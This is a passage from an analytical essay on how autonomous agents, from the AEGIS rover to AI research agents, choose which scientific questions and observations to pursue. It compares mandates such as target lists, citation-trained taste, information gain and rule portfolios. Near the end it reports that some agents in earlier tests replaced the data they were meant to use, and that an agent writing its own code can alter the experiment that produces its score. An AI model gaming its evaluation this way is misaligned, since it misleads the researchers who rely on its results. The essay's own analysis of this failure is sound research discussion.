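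In *§23. Economy of Research* (republished 2004), Peirce advises starting with the line of study that yields the most value for the effort, continuing until another would yield as much, and then carrying both forward. Suppose successive studies of an easy problem take a week each and are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, while a single study of a hard problem takes four weeks and is worth 12 points, or 3 a week. A team following Peirce would do two easy studies, then the hard one, then the third easy one. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops Peirce's approach into formal decision models. But the rule can order the studies only after someone has assigned the points.

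Other philosophers doubt that a general formula exists. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, defend an account in which knowledgeable people weigh an idea's likely virtues, such as explanatory power and coherence, and check that they make similar trade-offs in other cases. This typically doesn't reduce to a calculation. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, suggests that a general account may be impossible, because what deserves pursuit depends so much on the experimental context. *Sins of inquiry* (2022) instead judges research by whether it breaks norms for asking and answering questions. Such norms could stop an agent from pursuing bad questions, but the agent would still have to rank the good ones.

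A short rule could still exist but, more importantly, the rule may not need to be short. If people can recognise good questions without being able to say what makes them good, a model might learn from examples how to rank them.

### Would anyone notice a mistake?

AEGIS sends its list of candidates and its ranking settings to Earth, so the record does not always hide what a machine rejected. An agent could keep a similar log. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would have to enter every hypothesis before testing it, so that failed hypotheses would be recorded too. But neither the log nor the register would include questions the agent never generated.

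One way to find such questions is to look at what other researchers thought of. *IdeaTaste* compared agents' proposals with papers that people later published. The proposals matched the papers only about 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another, so they missed much of what people went on to study. But in a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper. This suggests that most of those proposals were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked, although the experts presumably share some of their field's blind spots.

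Human committees also overlook good questions, and their rejected proposals are often harder to find than AEGIS's rejected rocks. Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased, but argue that the right comparison is with science as a whole, where other people can criticise a result and try to replicate it. They cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for several years, but he eventually won a Nobel prize. His case shows that scientific communities make such mistakes but can correct them. Correction is less likely if many laboratories use agents that share the same preferences, and in Bisht and colleagues' experiment, models from different companies proposed similar hypotheses.

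An agent's poor choices might not matter if it works fast enough. Suppose 30 per cent of the experiments people choose are valuable, but only 5 per cent of those an agent chooses. If the agent runs 1,000 experiments while people run ten, it produces 50 valuable results and they produce three. This argument works when experiments are cheap and the aim is to make discoveries. It fails when each experiment takes months. It also fails when the aim is to estimate an average, because taking more measurements chosen by the same rule doesn't remove the bias.

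### Four mandates and what each would miss

Designers could give an agent one of four broad mandates.

| Mandate | What the agent would miss |
| --- | --- |
| Match a stated target list | Anything nobody thought to list |
| Copy expert preferences | Anything the experts undervalue |
| Maximise information gain | Possibilities missing from its model, and differences in importance between questions |
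| Follow a portfolio of rules | Ordinary things that no rule favours |

A target list works well when people know what they want, as AEGIS's success with bedrock shows. It works least well in open-ended research. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies an argument by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman to automated discovery. They hold that fixed objectives mislead on hard problems because the intermediate steps rarely look like progress. An agent scored only on its distance from the goal would discard those steps.

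An agent needs examples to copy expert preferences, and Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) took theirs from citation counts in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and it scored 83.1 per cent on papers published after the training period. They then used such a model to reward another model for proposing ideas predicted to have high impact.

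A model can learn a good deal about what scientists will cite. But Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations, so an agent trained this way would undervalue a careful but rarely cited negative result that saves ten laboratories a year of work. Predicting which papers will be popular also may not help an agent choose its own experiments. *rTaste* (2026) tested agents that proposed small experiments after reading a new paper. The agents forecast the outcomes better than a base rate did, but the study found no evidence that the experiment an agent preferred was better than the one it had written first.

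Information gain is most attractive when every likely result would be useful. Duerr and Fischer cite the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a lot whether or not they found the particle. To deal with possibilities missing from the model, Bisht and colleagues suggest an agent that keeps a network of hypotheses, adds new ones when it finds an anomaly, and then chooses the experiment with the highest expected gain. This would help if the agent recognised the anomaly, but it would still value every bit of information equally.

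### Giving each rule its own share

Wagstaff and colleagues made two suggestions for rovers, both of which are simple portfolios. A rover could select one priority target and one novel target per drive, or it could keep its default choice unless another target exceeded a novelty threshold.

Suppose a rover makes 100 drives and 10 of them end near something new. If it always measures one ordinary target and one chosen for novelty, it gives up 100 second-choice ordinary targets for at most 10 novel ones. Now suppose it has time for only one target per stop, and the detector's score passes the threshold at 8 of those 10 stops and, wrongly, at 9 of the other 90. The rover then gives up 17 ordinary targets for 8 novel ones, which is worthwhile if the team values a novel target more than about two ordinary ones. Setting the threshold is therefore a value judgement that the team can debate as a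 number.

Neither portfolio would find a common, dark rock that matches no priority and isn't novel. A random reserve could.

It might seem simpler to let several rules vote on every choice. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried this with AI agents that design programs for solving logic puzzles. Their agents wrote 42 ways of scoring a program, and the system combined the rankings by weighted vote:

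weight = max(median agreement with the other rankings, 0) × 0.9^age

Agreement runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and age is the number of rounds since the agents wrote the score.

Zhang and colleagues measured the largest puzzle, in variables, that a program could usually solve. Starting from 453 variables, two runs that combined the scores by voting reached 1,280 and 1,810. Two runs that used a single fixed score chosen by an expert reached 2,560 and 640. Voting may make the outcome depend less on luck, but four runs are too few to establish that.

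Voting would also be a poor way to protect novelty. Suppose a rover has three rules that favour pale bedrock and agree with one another at 0.8, plus a novelty rule that agrees with each of them at −0.2. The novelty rule's median agreement is −0.2, so its weight is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an informative majority from an echo chamber, and they let another AI agent adjust the weights. Giving each rule its own share of the observations avoids the problem, because the rules don't have to agree.

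### When the measure becomes the target

Any of these mandates can fail if the agent pursues the score instead of what the score is meant to measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour.

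Selection alone can make a useful score fail. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 ideas whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The scores are correct, except that a fault adds 20 points to ten random ideas. The 200 highest-scoring ideas have an average value of about 8.8, so the score is useful. But the top 20 average only 7.5, and the top ten, all of them faulty, average about 5, no better than ideas picked at random. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as extreme errors become more common.

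A proxy can also stop guiding improvement once agents already do well on it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agents scored each program only by how many 320-variable puzzles it solved. After 62 new designs, the largest puzzle they could usually solve had 453 variables, the same as at the start. The starting program could already handle smaller puzzles, so the score did little to favor programs that would work on larger ones.

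Bisht and colleagues argue that AI is pushing science towards whatever is easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy, ignore what they can't quantify, presume it is unimportant, and finally deny it exists. In their main example, the search for solid battery materials, an AI system can generate candidates that should conduct ions well. But a working battery also needs a material that manufacturers can produce and that stays stable in contact with other parts, and people still have to decide which of these problems is holding the field back.

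But measurable problems can be important. A battery material that conducts badly is useless, and predicting protein shapes was valuable partly because researchers could check the answers. Bisht and colleagues reply that people had posed the protein problem 50 years earlier and had chosen the test for success. That is a good argument against the claim that AlphaFold can choose its own problems, but it doesn't show that this problem was a poor choice.

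Ease of measurement also belongs in Peirce's calculation, because it reduces the resources needed to get an answer. But it is a mistake to also count it as value, or to give a hard problem no value because nobody has a score for it. In the example with two problems, an agent that gave the hard problem zero points would keep studying the easy one, even when another study of it was worth only 1 point.

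### The case against copying people

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to training AI systems on observed human preferences before deployment. They argue that this builds the biases of a human sample into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

Some of these biases are familiar from surveys. The people who supply the preferences may differ from those the system is supposed to serve, and people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't remove these biases. Preferences can also change in response to the AI, which Rodemann and colleagues call *reflexivity*.

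They also argue more broadly from the observation selection effect, which is that people can only observe a universe in which observers can exist. They conclude that a system trained on what people notice and find useful will miss structures in nature that people don't notice or have no use for. This warning is plausible, but they don't measure how much such a system would miss.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend *prescriptive alignment* instead, in which designers state principles openly. One such principle is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People often break this rule even though they accept it, so an agent that copied their choices would copy their inconsistency. Where designers can't state principles in advance, Rodemann and colleagues prefer to inspect a system's behaviour and correct it after deployment.

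In their case study, Rodemann and colleagues compared two methods of generating text from the same language model. DoubleExp scored higher on similarity to human writing, by 87.2 to 82.8, while contrastive search scored higher on a measure of coherence and lack of repetition. Human judges preferred contrastive search for coherence by 66 to 34 per cent, so imitating human writing was not the best way to produce text that people liked. But the researchers needed human preferences to show this, which supports an objection they discuss, that even a system based on principles needs testing against what people think of the results. They answer that such tests should be a secondary check, because benchmarks can carry the same human biases.

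A second objection is that performance may matter more than these biases. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that training on human feedback has produced smaller models that perform well on specific tasks. A third objection is that their argument may count against any alignment at all when the aim is scientific discovery. They mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples and surpassed a version that had learned from human games. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and science has no comparable rule for deciding which questions deserve an answer. Rodemann and colleagues reject abandoning alignment, because people could lose control of AI systems.

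Their alternative is incomplete as a way to choose observations. Principles of consistency can remove contradictions from a ranking, but they don't determine what should come first. For example, a rover that always prefers the paler of two rocks satisfies transitivity, whether or not pale rocks deserve priority. Designers would still have to add a principle about what matters in science, and scientists agree much less about that than about transitivity. One clear advantage of open principles is that critics can read them and object.

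### Why a rover is easier to instruct than a research agent

AEGIS already has this advantage, because its rule is a short list of features and weights that people can read and reset with each set of commands. For a more independent spacecraft, Castano and colleagues propose that scientists revisit its goals before each flyby or group of flybys, using the latest data.

A research agent's preferences come partly from its instructions and partly from its training, and nobody can read the trained preferences as a list of weights. The agent can also make thousands of choices between human reviews. In Zhang and colleagues' system, people set the overall goal, but AI agents wrote the scoring rules and adjusted their weights during the search. A team could require human approval for each change, as with a rover's commands, but that would make the search much slower.

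The agent also has more ways to exploit a faulty score. AEGIS can pick a bright patch of sand by mistake, but it can't alter a rock to raise the rock's score. An agent that writes its own code can change the experiment that produces its score, and some agents in earlier tests replaced the data they were supposed to use. Experience with rovers is therefore a good guide to selection errors, but not to this kind of failure.

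In other respects, a research agent is easier to correct. A rover usually can't return to a rock it has passed, but an agent working on a computer can often go back to a question it neglected. Its operators can also run copies with different mandates on the same problem and compare what each one chooses, which a mission with a single rover can do only in simulation. These options are less useful when the agent controls a laboratory, because an experiment may use up a rare sample or months of equipment time.
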